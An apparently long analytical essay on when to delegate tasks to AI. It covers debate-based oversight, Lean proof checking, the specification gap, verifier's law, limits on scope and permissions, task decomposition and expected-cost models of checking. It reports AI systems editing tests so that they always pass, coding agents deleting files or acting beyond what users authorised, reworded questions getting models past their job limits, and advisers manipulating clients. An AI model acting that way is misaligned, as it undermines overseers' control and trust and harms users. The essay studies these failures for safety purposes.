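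Spot checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If one step of a 10,000-step argument is flawed, inspecting 100 steps at random finds it 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument on the strength of a debate only if it is small enough for a debater to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could overturn its conclusion.

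Later work has mostly pursued robustness or avoided the problem by accepting other drawbacks. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) keeps the number of human judgements bounded however long the computation is, but Alice has to write out her whole argument in a form that people could judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob gives a probability that each of Alice's supporting claims is true instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, she can't, and Bob wins. This keeps the catch rate high but causes more false alarms, because Alice also loses with correct arguments that depend delicately on many uncertain claims.

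*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that shows why robustness helps. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the correct papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds of all the papers are correct and support it. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites. Bob can check one of her citations at random and will expose her at least a quarter of the time. Ten random checks would expose her at least 94% of the time. If Alice instead cites 50 papers out of 99, a single false citation could overturn her claim, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let him object that her claim is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

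The same sampling works when each supporting claim rests on further claims. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, a single run has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 runs catch it 95% of the time. If every claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would mean judging nearly a million claims. In this method, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whereas the prover-estimator method's guarantee holds only on average. But Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions one at a time. Checking a delicate argument that rests on fuzzy judgements still takes a lot of work with this kind of debate.

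### Proofs that a computer can check

An earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed. Human readers often miss such errors, and they cannot read everything. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics that Lean helps to remove. Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel.

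In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three within a day because a sign error in one also ruined a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, as Xena reports, but none of those three did. Other manuscripts may also have errors that nobody had caught by then, and experts could need a long time to read the rest carefully.

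The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In August 2026 Lean's developers published accounts of errors in the kernel that could have let it accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the new checkers they have since added. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that what it accepts is consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce faults, so its developers also made a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to share them.

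When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians checked it with the proof checker con-leche. Breitner, who supervised the checker's development, had not by then seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). With several independent checkers available, an invalid proof is now very unlikely to be accepted.

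### The specification gap

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, and a test suite confirms that code passes the tests, but neither shows that the statement or the tests capture what somebody wanted. The difference between what was specified and what was wanted is called the specification gap.

Xena gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. This error would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement and the mistake would soon be noticed. An error that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both above 3 and below 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

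Software has the same problem. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list, but tests only that the output is in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list would pass every test. An AI can also change the specification itself. Li and colleagues note that when developers set up coding exercises carelessly, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass.

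The proof checker therefore catches nearly all invalid proofs but no misstated theorems. Somebody has to read the statement, and the amount of work that takes varies enormously. A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the mistake in the Fermat example in two lines. But stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. A recent computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's writer had not met anybody who had carefully checked all the important ones. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false.

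Sometimes the gap between a paper and its Lean code is easy to see. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that a computer had checked the main result. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically checked that the formal and informal statements match, although Xena gives no reason to expect failures.

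In mathematics the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so reading the statement takes much less work. For work with less exact goals, a full specification could be as long as the work itself, and people leave much of it unwritten. Li and colleagues describe an AI agent doing social science research that calculates statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then reports the most surprising one. Recalculation could confirm every number in its paper, but the finding would still be worthless, because with that many subgroups some will look surprising by chance. Nobody thought to specify that the agent must not choose its question this way.

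### Verifier's law and the tasks left over

How easily a task can be checked also affects how good AI becomes at it. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the gap between solving and checking was becoming one of the most important ideas in AI. According to his "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and AI will eventually master every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese summary of the post, lists his five conditions for easy verification: there is an objectively right answer, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank answers by how good they are.

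Most of these conditions restate that checking should be quick, take little effort and produce few mistakes. Ranking is the exception, because someone deciding whether to rely on an answer mainly needs to know whether it is good enough, while an AI in training learns more from a score that shows which of two failed attempts came closer.

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy made a related argument in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He says verifiability is the feature of a task that best predicts whether AI can learn it, because it determines how far an AI can "practice" the task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model must therefore be able to restart the task and attempt it efficiently.

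The mathematical results of 2026 fit the law well, but it is only approximate. Verifiability has no single unit, so "proportional" can't be exact, and an easy check helps only if a developer trains on it. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy attributes the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the training data the developer chose. He also thinks that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

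If that is right, AI is likely to be less reliable at the remaining tasks, because developers had no easy check to train against, and users have no easy way to catch its errors. The foundation director choosing between research programmes faces both problems, unlike the mathematician with a proof checker. A model's successes in mathematics and coding are therefore weak evidence that its advice on what to fund is good.

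An imperfect check can also mislead people about hard tasks. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a check catches 99% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. Out of 10,000 attempts, all 100 right answers pass, and so do 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. If the AI keeps trying until an answer passes, that answer is wrong about half the time. If the AI were right in half of its attempts, the same check would leave an error rate of only about 1%. Training on such a check has a similar effect because it also rewards the wrong answers that pass, so the AI may learn to produce more of those.

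Some tasks are harder to check than to do. In Wei's examples, given in NOTA6, checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis thought of in a minute may take years to test. AI safety researchers disagree about whether evaluation is generally easier than generation. But preparation can make a task easier to verify. Wei points out that a competition problem becomes easy to mark once someone has written an answer key, and a program becomes easier to check once it has thorough tests. The director could, for example, ask for a forecast of what each programme will publish within a year, and have an assistant confirm that the cited papers exist and support the claims made for them. These checks would catch a careless or dishonest adviser, but wouldn't show which programme deserves the money.

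## Scope: how narrow the task and the AI's authority are

When an AI's answers are hard to check, an organisation can still limit what it asks the AI to do and what it lets the AI access or change. People call this kind of delegation "narrow", but the word can mean at least four different things.

An online shop might use an AI to handle refunds. The range of inputs is narrow if the AI sees only a form with an order number and a reason picked from a menu, and wide if it reads whatever customers write. The goal is closed if the AI has to decide whether an order meets the refund policy, and open if the shop tells it to keep customers happy. The task might end after one decision or continue through a dispute that runs for weeks. The AI's permissions might let it only recommend refunds, or also pay them.

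The shop can set each of these separately. An AI that reads any email but can only make recommendations has wide inputs and narrow permissions. The reverse, an AI that sees only the form but can pay out any amount, is probably more dangerous.

### A general model in a narrow job

The breadth of the system itself is a fifth factor, which people often confuse with the other four. The shop's AI is probably a general model instructed to handle refunds. It can still write poems or give legal advice, and whether it does depends on how well it follows its instructions.

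In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stay within a narrow job. They gave models 21 such jobs, with written rules about which questions to answer and which to refuse, then asked exam questions on unrelated subjects. In English, Qwen-3 235B refused 99% of these, GPT-OSS 120B 80% and Llama-3.3 70B 70%. When another AI reworded the questions to look like part of the job, refusals fell to 29%, 36% and 4% respectively. Mistral 24B still refused 76% of the reworded questions, but it also refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

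Newer models may do better. The result's importance is also debatable, since answering a stray exam question does no harm. Lei and colleagues treat it as a sign that the operator has lost control of the system, but a model might refuse dangerous requests more often than harmless ones.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and found that the agents sometimes deleted unrelated files or rewrote settings that the user had never mentioned. Claude Code did this in 0.0% of scenarios when a sentence in the prompt stated what the user had authorised, and in 17.1% when that sentence was removed. Removing it raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every underlying model they compared. Stating the limits therefore helps, but users have to think of doing so. Unrequested actions were also much rarer in OpenHands, which asks before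 continuing, than in more permissive products, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers the same experiments.

Agents also overstep in ordinary use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users met when delegating. In 498 cases (7.5%) the agent went beyond the task, and in 276 (4.2%) it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Agents asked unnecessarily in only 81 cases (1.2%), although users may be more likely to report damage than needless questions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases and sorts the pressures that can push agents past their limits into 14 kinds, only two of them malicious.

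Permissions are a firmer limit than instructions, because an agent without access to the payment system cannot pay anyone, even if it misunderstands its task. But permissions are often too coarse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the day's goals, such as calling an airport when nobody had asked for a call, or reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Spending, sending and deleting each included both necessary and excessive actions, so a user who allowed all sending would permit some excessive actions, and one who forbade it would block some necessary ones.

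In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend finer permissions, such as letting an agent read one project folder without changing it, or granting sensitive access only for as long as the task lasts. An agent that passes part of its work to another should pass on only the access that part needs, to limit the damage if something goes wrong further down the chain. This still leaves the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent into misusing permissions it legitimately holds. If the shop's AI may pay refunds of up to £50, one fraudulent email could obtain £50, and a thousand could obtain £50,000 unless the shop also caps the total.

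### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019) makes the best-known case for relying on narrow tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Much work on AI safety at the time concerned a single, highly capable agent pursuing an open-ended goal. Drexler instead proposed a collection of AI services that would each do a bounded task and together could do anything such an agent could. In his proposal, developers bound each task by limiting its purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects.

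His model case is translation. A translation system takes in text, returns text and stops. It may need to know a lot about chemistry, history and human motives to translate well, but it doesn't need any plans for the world. A stable, single-purpose product is also well suited to extensive testing before anyone uses it.

Drexler also expected the systems themselves to be narrow. He argued that competition would remove unneeded abilities because they use up resources, so a translation system would reliably lack the ability to plan a car's route. This prediction has held up poorly, because developers found it more economical to train one general model and adapt it to many jobs. The same model can now translate a letter and plan a route. The argument about tasks holds up better, since a general model that translates one document and stops is still doing a bounded task. But its operator can no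 longer assume that it lacks other abilities. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler replies that general models increasingly direct specialised agents, so that being a generalist becomes one more specialised role.

Drexler's point about goals is more durable, and it applies even to an AI that only gives advice. Suppose an adviser can recommend a plan worth £100,000 that the client will accept half the time, or a plan worth £80,000 that the client will accept nine times in ten. If developers train the adviser to produce results, it will favour the second plan, which yields £72,000 on average against £50,000 for the first. It would do better still by exaggerating the first plan's merits until the client gave in. If developers instead score advice by what would happen if the client followed it, the first plan scores higher, at £100,000 against £80,000, and manipulation gains nothing because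 the chance of acceptance doesn't affect the score. He warns that competition may still favour advisers that tell clients what they like to hear.

The main objection to Drexler's proposal comes from *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he revised as he wrote. He could not see how separate services for understanding an idea and for writing an essay would share that impression. People could in theory design the connections between services, but AI systems often work better when training shapes their internal connections.

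Ngo adds that some overseer has to combine the services. To handle new tasks, it would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, so it would have the breadth that Drexler removed from the individual services. Firms would also be under pressure to take people out of the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the firm has little reason to keep one, and it might end up with a system told simply to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

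Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* divides up the overseer's job as well. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other AIs, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks on fixed budgets, and further systems review the results. Safety depends on how the parts check each other, so no single part has to be fully trustworthy. This addresses the worry about one powerful overseer better than the worry about competition, since a firm that doesn't wait for people to choose a plan will move faster.

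The objection shows that people who delegate only narrow tasks give up some benefits and may fall behind rivals who delegate broader ones, but it does not show that narrow tasks are as risky as broad ones.

### Why narrowness should help, and when it doesn't

Tests can cover a larger share of the possible inputs when the range of inputs is narrower. If the refund form has three menus of ten options each, there are 1,000 possible forms and the shop can test them all, but with ten such menus there are ten billion. A task can be narrow in every other way and still have an enormous range of inputs. In translation, for example, the text could be about anything, so tests can cover only a small fraction of what people might write.

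A closed goal usually makes it easier to write down what counts as success. Two clerks would apply "refund unopened items within 30 days" in the same way, but not "keep customers happy". Yet Tomašev and colleagues give designing "a compelling logo" as an example of a highly subjective task, even though a logo is a single small product. An AI that may attempt any problem in mathematics has a very broad task, but a proof checker can test every formal proof it returns. Somebody still has to read the statements being proved, but restricting the AI to geometry would add little safety.

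The damage an error can do depends almost entirely on what the AI is permitted to do and whether anyone can undo the result, so narrowing the task doesn't necessarily limit it. The hospital's dosing AI returns only one number per patient, but a wrong number can kill the patient. A system that only decides when to open a dam's floodgates has a closed goal and two possible outputs, yet one wrong decision could drown a town.

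Limits on authority are valuable because they hold even if the AI is unreliable in ways nobody has discovered. Tomašev and colleagues discuss AP2, a payment protocol in which a user signs a mandate for what an agent may spend. If the mandate sets a total limit of £200, the user can lose at most £200 of the money it covers, whatever the agent's error rate. However, the mandate limits only spending. An agent could stay within the limit and still buy a £150 train ticket for the wrong day, which might cause the user to miss a wedding.

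### Splitting a task until someone can check the parts

If a task is too broad to check, the delegator can try to break it into smaller ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for this that they call "contract-first decomposition". In outline, it works like this:

1. Before handing over a task, write down what a correct result must look like and how someone will verify it.
2. If a precise and affordable check exists, hand the task over.
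3. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, split the task and apply the same test to each part.
4. Keep splitting until every part matches a check that is actually available, and mark the parts that need a person.

Suppose a health agency wants a review of the evidence on whether text-message reminders get more people vaccinated. An AI could write thirty pages quickly, but checking them would mean redoing much of the research, so the agency splits the job.

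| Part | What the AI returns | How the agency checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A list of 2,000 possibly relevant papers, with the search terms | Staff rerun the search and look for 20 trials they already know |
| Screening | A decision to keep or drop each paper, with a reason | Staff reread a random sample of the dropped papers |
| Extraction | The figures from each trial, with page numbers | Staff compare the figures with the pages |
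| Calculation | The average effect, with the code | A second program repeats the calculation |
| Recommendation | Nothing | Staff decide for themselves |

Some parts need splitting again. Nobody can quickly check the answer to "Was this trial well run?", but it contains smaller questions, such as whether the paper describes how the researchers randomly assigned people to groups. The AI can answer that by pointing to a sentence. Further splitting won't remove the need to judge whether a flaw is serious enough to discount the trial.

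Even a part with a clear check may be less secure than it looks. Suppose the AI keeps 100 papers and drops 1,900, and staff reread 100 of the dropped ones and find no mistakes. At 95% confidence, they still can't rule out that the AI wrongly dropped more than 50 papers, over half as many as it kept. To rule out even five wrongly dropped papers at the same confidence, staff would have to reread about 860.

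The rule is part of a framework meant for a future in which agents routinely hire other agents and people. A delegator compares several ways of splitting a job, then advertises the parts and takes bids. A contract for each part sets the agent's role, its access to data, how often it reports and how the result will be verified. The delegator can inspect the result directly or pay a trusted auditor. It can also require a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly, or have several agents judge the work and reward those who agree with the majority. The majority method is weak if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

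When agent A hires B and B hires C, B has to check C's work and answer to A for it. A checks B's own work and a signed record showing that B checked C's. At some points in a long chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. The system can automatically reassign a failed part if the failure is reversible, but if the part is irreversible and high-stakes, the system must halt the work or refer the failure to a person. Small, routine jobs can skip these procedures, which would take more effort than the jobs are worth.

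The paper reports no experiments with this design. Existing tools also did not fully implement it when the paper came out in February 2026. For example, A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, accepted a task as finished once an agent marked it complete, without further verification.

### Where splitting breaks down

Choosing how to split a task is a judgement, and checking the parts does not test it. By searching only for trials, the health agency excludes interviews in which people explain why they ignored their reminders. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator compare alternative splits by their estimated success rate, cost and duration. Those estimates may show which split is easiest to complete, but they don't show which one answers the agency's question. If the agency lets an AI choose the split, it unknowingly delegates the part of the job that is hardest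 to check.

Errors can also arise when the parts are combined. One agent might record the percentage of people who got vaccinated while the next expects the percentage who did not. Each has followed its own instructions, but the combined result is backwards. The agency can prevent this by specifying the format, if somebody foresees the problem. It is harder to foresee that two papers with different titles describe the same trial. An agent that reads one paper at a time will extract both sets of figures correctly, and the calculation will count the trial twice. Somebody who had read all the papers might notice the duplication. Ngo doubted that separate services could share this kind of overall impression.

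Small misunderstandings can spread through long chains of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. An agent that accepts any request that breaks no explicit rule will pass a slightly wrong instruction to the next agent, which does the same. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests, although too many questions would get the people in charge into the habit of approving everything.

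Even if every part is correct and every connection works, the whole can be wrong. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu et al., 2026), a proposal for evaluating platforms that sell agents' services, mentions working code that breaks a program's existing functions and a report full of charts built on an unsuitable analysis. The vaccination review could fail in the same way. Suppose researchers ran ten trials of equal size but published only six. Those six found that reminders raised vaccination by an average of four percentage points, while the four unpublished trials found an average fall of one point. The average across all ten is a rise of two points, but the review reports four, even though every figure in it matches its source and the arithmetic is right.

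Tomašev and colleagues point out that a dishonest user can exploit this by breaking a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces, so that no agent sees enough to refuse. One agent might write a polite letter from a bank while another compiles a list of recently widowed pensioners.

The health agency can lower the risk by checking the review's overall answer as well as its parts, for example against a large trial that it kept out of the AI's search. Often no such trial exists, and somebody has to read enough of the papers to form their own view, which is much of the work the agency hoped to avoid.

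## Weighing the criteria together: a cost model of delegation

Whether that reading is worth the agency's time depends on how long it takes, how many errors it would catch, and how much harm a wrong review would do. The same calculation applies to any delegation, and it compares three options: a person does the task, the AI does it unchecked, or the AI does it and a person checks the result.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses a similar comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures in a system. The designer estimates how common failures are, how often the person and the machine would each miss one or raise a false alarm, and what each right or wrong decision is worth, then picks the option with the higher expected value. If a person will check the machine's work, the designer also needs to estimate how much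 effort the check takes and what share of the machine's errors it catches.

### A worked example

Suppose a clerk needs £60 worth of time to prepare a customs declaration and gets 5% of them wrong. An AI prepares one for nothing and gets 10% wrong. A colleague can check the AI's version for £15 and catches 80% of its errors, and the clerk then redoes the faulty declarations by hand. Each error that nobody catches costs the firm £1,000. The expected costs per declaration are:

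- By hand: 60 + 0.05 × 1,000 = £110
- AI, unchecked: 0.10 × 1,000 = £100
- AI, checked: 15 + 0.08 × 110 + 0.02 × 1,000 = £43.80

In the last line, 0.08 is the share of declarations in which the check catches an error. Redoing one of these costs £110 rather than £60, because the clerk may get it wrong too. The remaining 0.02 is the share in which the check misses an error.

Changing one number at a time gives quite different results:

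| Cost of an uncaught error | Catch rate | By hand | AI, unchecked | AI, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 80% | £110 | £100 | £43.80 |
| £100 | 80% | £65 | £10 | £22.20 |
| £1,000 | 20% | £110 | £100 | £97.20 |

When an error costs £100, the check catches as many errors as before, but catching them saves too little to justify spending £15 on every declaration. A check that catches only 20% of errors is hardly better than no check.

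A check is worth its cost c if c < e × k × (L − H), where e is the AI's error rate, k is the catch rate, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and H is the full expected cost of doing the task by hand. With the other numbers as in the first row, checking is worthwhile if an uncaught error costs more than about £260, or if the catch rate is above about 17%.

A more reliable AI weakens the case for checking. If the AI's error rate fell to 2%, unchecked delegation would cost £20 and checked delegation £20.80, so the firm could sensibly stop checking. But it would then be slow to notice if the error rate rose again, which is a reason to keep checking a sample.

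False alarms make less difference here. If the colleague also rejected 5% of the correct declarations and the clerk redid them, checked delegation would cost about £4.95 more but still less than half as much as either alternative.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) concludes that an AI tool is worth using even if people review everything it produces, as long as checking takes much less work than producing, but not where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. The second conclusion depends on how much an error costs. If the check cost £60, as much as doing the task, checked delegation would cost £67.20 when an error costs £100, slightly more than the £65 for working by hand. But when an error costs £1,000, checked delegation would cost £88.80, against £110 by hand, because only 2.4% of checked declarations would end up wrong.

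Ahuja also measured how much output people need to review, using six kinds of document work from financial services and four AI models. Without stated confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything and had to read all the output. When the AI had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they could read only the least confident 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Asking the AI to check itself as well reduced the share to 44%, but the limit held in only 16 of 20. Most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones, so real work would probably need more review.

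For the customs firm, checking only 49% of declarations would cut the checking cost per declaration from £15 to £7.35. If nine in ten of the AI's errors were in the checked declarations, the overall catch rate would fall to 72% and the total cost would be £43.30, almost the same as before. If only eight in ten were, the total would rise to £50.40. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for systems that use a cheap check first and an expensive one only when needed. Reducing both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections may require using the expensive check more often.

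### When the worker and the firm have different stakes

So far, whoever chooses how to do the task also bears all the costs. In a firm, a worker often makes the choice and the firm pays for most of the errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this case. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing the task to the AI, and s, the effort to spend on checking. Both range from 0 to 1. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task. The probability of a correct result is

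p(d, s) = (1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

where w is the worker's own success rate, a is the AI's, and φ(s) is the catch rate at effort s. The three terms are the three ways to succeed: the worker does the task correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and then gets it right. For a customs declaration that the AI prepares and a person checks, this gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.976, which leaves the 2.4% error rate mentioned above.

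The worker weighs success against their own effort, but the institution usually cares more about success and less about the worker's effort. Suppose the clerk now does the checking, an uncaught error costs the clerk £100 in lost bonus and the firm £1,000, and the firm bears only 30% of the cost of the clerk's effort because much of the work is unpaid overtime.

| | By hand | AI, unchecked | AI, checked |
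|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the clerk | £65 | £10 | £22.20 |
| Cost to the firm | £68 | £100 | £29.90 |

The clerk will delegate without checking. The firm's cost rises from £68 to £100 per declaration, although checked delegation would lower it to about £30. The clerk has picked the option that is cheapest for them, and isn't lazy, biased or mistaken about the AI. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation.

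Behaviour can also change abruptly. For any given level of checking, the worker's net benefit rises or falls in a straight line as d increases, so if delegating a little is worthwhile, delegating everything is better still. The worker therefore does everything by hand, delegates everything unchecked, or delegates everything and checks it. In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 14 units more to the worker than a failure, so working by hand gains the worker 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units. A worker who is poor at checking will do every task by hand if that takes 1.39 units of effort, but will delegate every task if it takes 1.41, which lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%.

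A better AI can therefore lead to worse work. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the gain from working by hand falls to 0.7 units. A poor checker who needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand will now delegate it, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Becoming better at checking can have the same effect. A worker who needs 1.25 units to do the task by hand will start delegating once they check well enough that catching about 22% of the AI's errors is worth the effort, and their success rate falls from 75% to about 71%.

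Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. The clinician got all 14 findings right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help. The AI alone got them all right in 14 cases. Working with the AI took the clinician about a third less time. These figures imply a catch rate of only 9%. One clinician and 38 cases are too few to confirm the theory. The researchers had also removed the few cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI answer, because the model doesn't allow for false alarms.

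The all-or-nothing switches come from assuming a straight-line relationship between delegation and benefit. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegated only part of their work and the transitions became smoother. Over-delegation remained after this change, and also when they let task difficulty vary or spread the checking over several rounds.

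Access to AI can leave the institution worse off only because the worker and the institution value success and effort differently. If they valued them equally, the worker would use AI only when doing so benefited both. Unchecked delegation also lowers the success rate only if the AI is less accurate than the worker. Suppose the customs AI made errors in 3% of declarations, compared with the clerk's 5%. Unchecked delegation would then cost the firm £30, much less than the £68 it paid before. The firm would still miss a further saving, since checked delegation would cost it only about £12. As AI overtakes workers on more tasks, the typical loss will probably be a missed saving like this one.

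The model also assumes that the institution rewards results and not checking. In the customs example with a 10% error rate, paying the clerk slightly more than £12.20 per check would be enough to persuade them to check, and each check would save the firm about £70 before deducting that payment. But the firm has to be able to tell a real check from a click on "approve". Over-delegation can happen without mistaken beliefs, but they can make it worse. When Huang and colleagues let workers overestimate the AI's success rate, more of them over-delegated.

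The basic trade-off between effort and loss matches how people behave. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies of over-reliance in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the loss from an error was more obvious.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe the same conflict between firms and everyone else. They sort work by how much it costs to automate and to verify. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where a firm can profit from deploying unverified AI while other people bear some of the losses. They expect this zone to grow because computing keeps getting cheaper while verification takes human time. Their argument is stronger for work that only people can judge than for work like formal proofs, where a program does most of the checking.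 They also warn that using one AI to check another gives false confidence if both have the same blind spots.

### Whether the criteria can replace one another

None of the three criteria is necessary in every case. A mathematician with a proof checker can use a very unreliable AI and let it attempt any problem in mathematics. A shopkeeper can rely on a calculator without checking its sums.

Reliability and verifiability can largely substitute for each other, because the rate of undetected errors is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the check misses. If an AI errs in 10% of cases and a check catches 80% of the errors, 2% of cases contain an undetected error, the same as with an unchecked AI that errs in 2% of cases. But an improvement in one can come with a decline in the other. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5% but the remaining errors are subtler, so that the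 catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, 2% of cases still contain an undetected error.

Scope affects the other numbers in the calculation but has no term of its own. It can make up for poor reliability and weak checks only if it limits the damage from errors, as a spending cap does.

Even together, the three criteria are not sufficient. The first two rows of the customs table describe the same AI, task and check, and differ only in the cost of an error, yet checking is the best choice in one row and a waste of money in the other.

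The calculation also only ranks the options against each other, so even the best one may be unsafe. If every way of choosing a patient's dose leaves an unacceptable risk of death, the hospital needs a better check or a different treatment.

### Stakes and reversibility

The loss from an error depends partly on whether somebody can undo it. Suppose the customs office lets the firm correct a declaration within 30 days for £50, and an audit that the firm runs anyway finds 90% of errors in time. The average error then costs 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = £145 instead of £1,000. Checking starts to pay only at £260, so the firm can in effect rely on the audit instead of checking declarations before they go out. Unchecked delegation becomes the cheapest option, at £14.50 against £23.30 with a check.

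*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that builds and defends software, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". It also lists severity, verifiability and two properties that are easy to overlook. The first is whether a competent person has time to review the action before it must happen. If not, prior approval is impossible, however easy the review would be. The second is whether an attacker can influence what the AI sees, because its past error rate may then be a poor guide to its future errors.

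Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a file on one's own computer doesn't withdraw a version that has already been shared, and cancelling an agent's action doesn't remove data the agent has already copied. Actions that are harder to repair need more evidence and independent review beforehand.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) turns this into a rule for software. It sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, and by default the software asks a person before the agent takes an action in the three least reversible. Reversibility is meant to supplement judgements of severity, not replace them, because some irreversible actions, such as sending a thank-you note, are almost always harmless, while a reversible one, such as switching off a hospital's power for a minute, could kill someone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework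 for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore classifies actions by both reversibility and impact. It always blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones go ahead automatically, and sends the rest to a person. This avoids asking for so many approvals that people click through them without thinking.

Simple expected-cost sums can also go wrong when an action is irreversible. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that standard expected-value reasoning favours irreversible action because it treats a decision as a single calculation and undervalues keeping options open. For example, an AI agent might propose deleting an old archive to save £100 in storage, when there is a 5% chance that a lawsuit will require the archive and not having it will cost £1,500. Deleting it now gains £25 on average. But if the firm will know in a month whether the lawsuit is coming, and keeping the archive until then costs £10, waiting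 gains £85 on average. An expected-value calculation gets this right if it includes waiting as an option, but an agent that considers only "delete" and "keep" will delete the archive now.

### HAIF: a rule instead of a calculation

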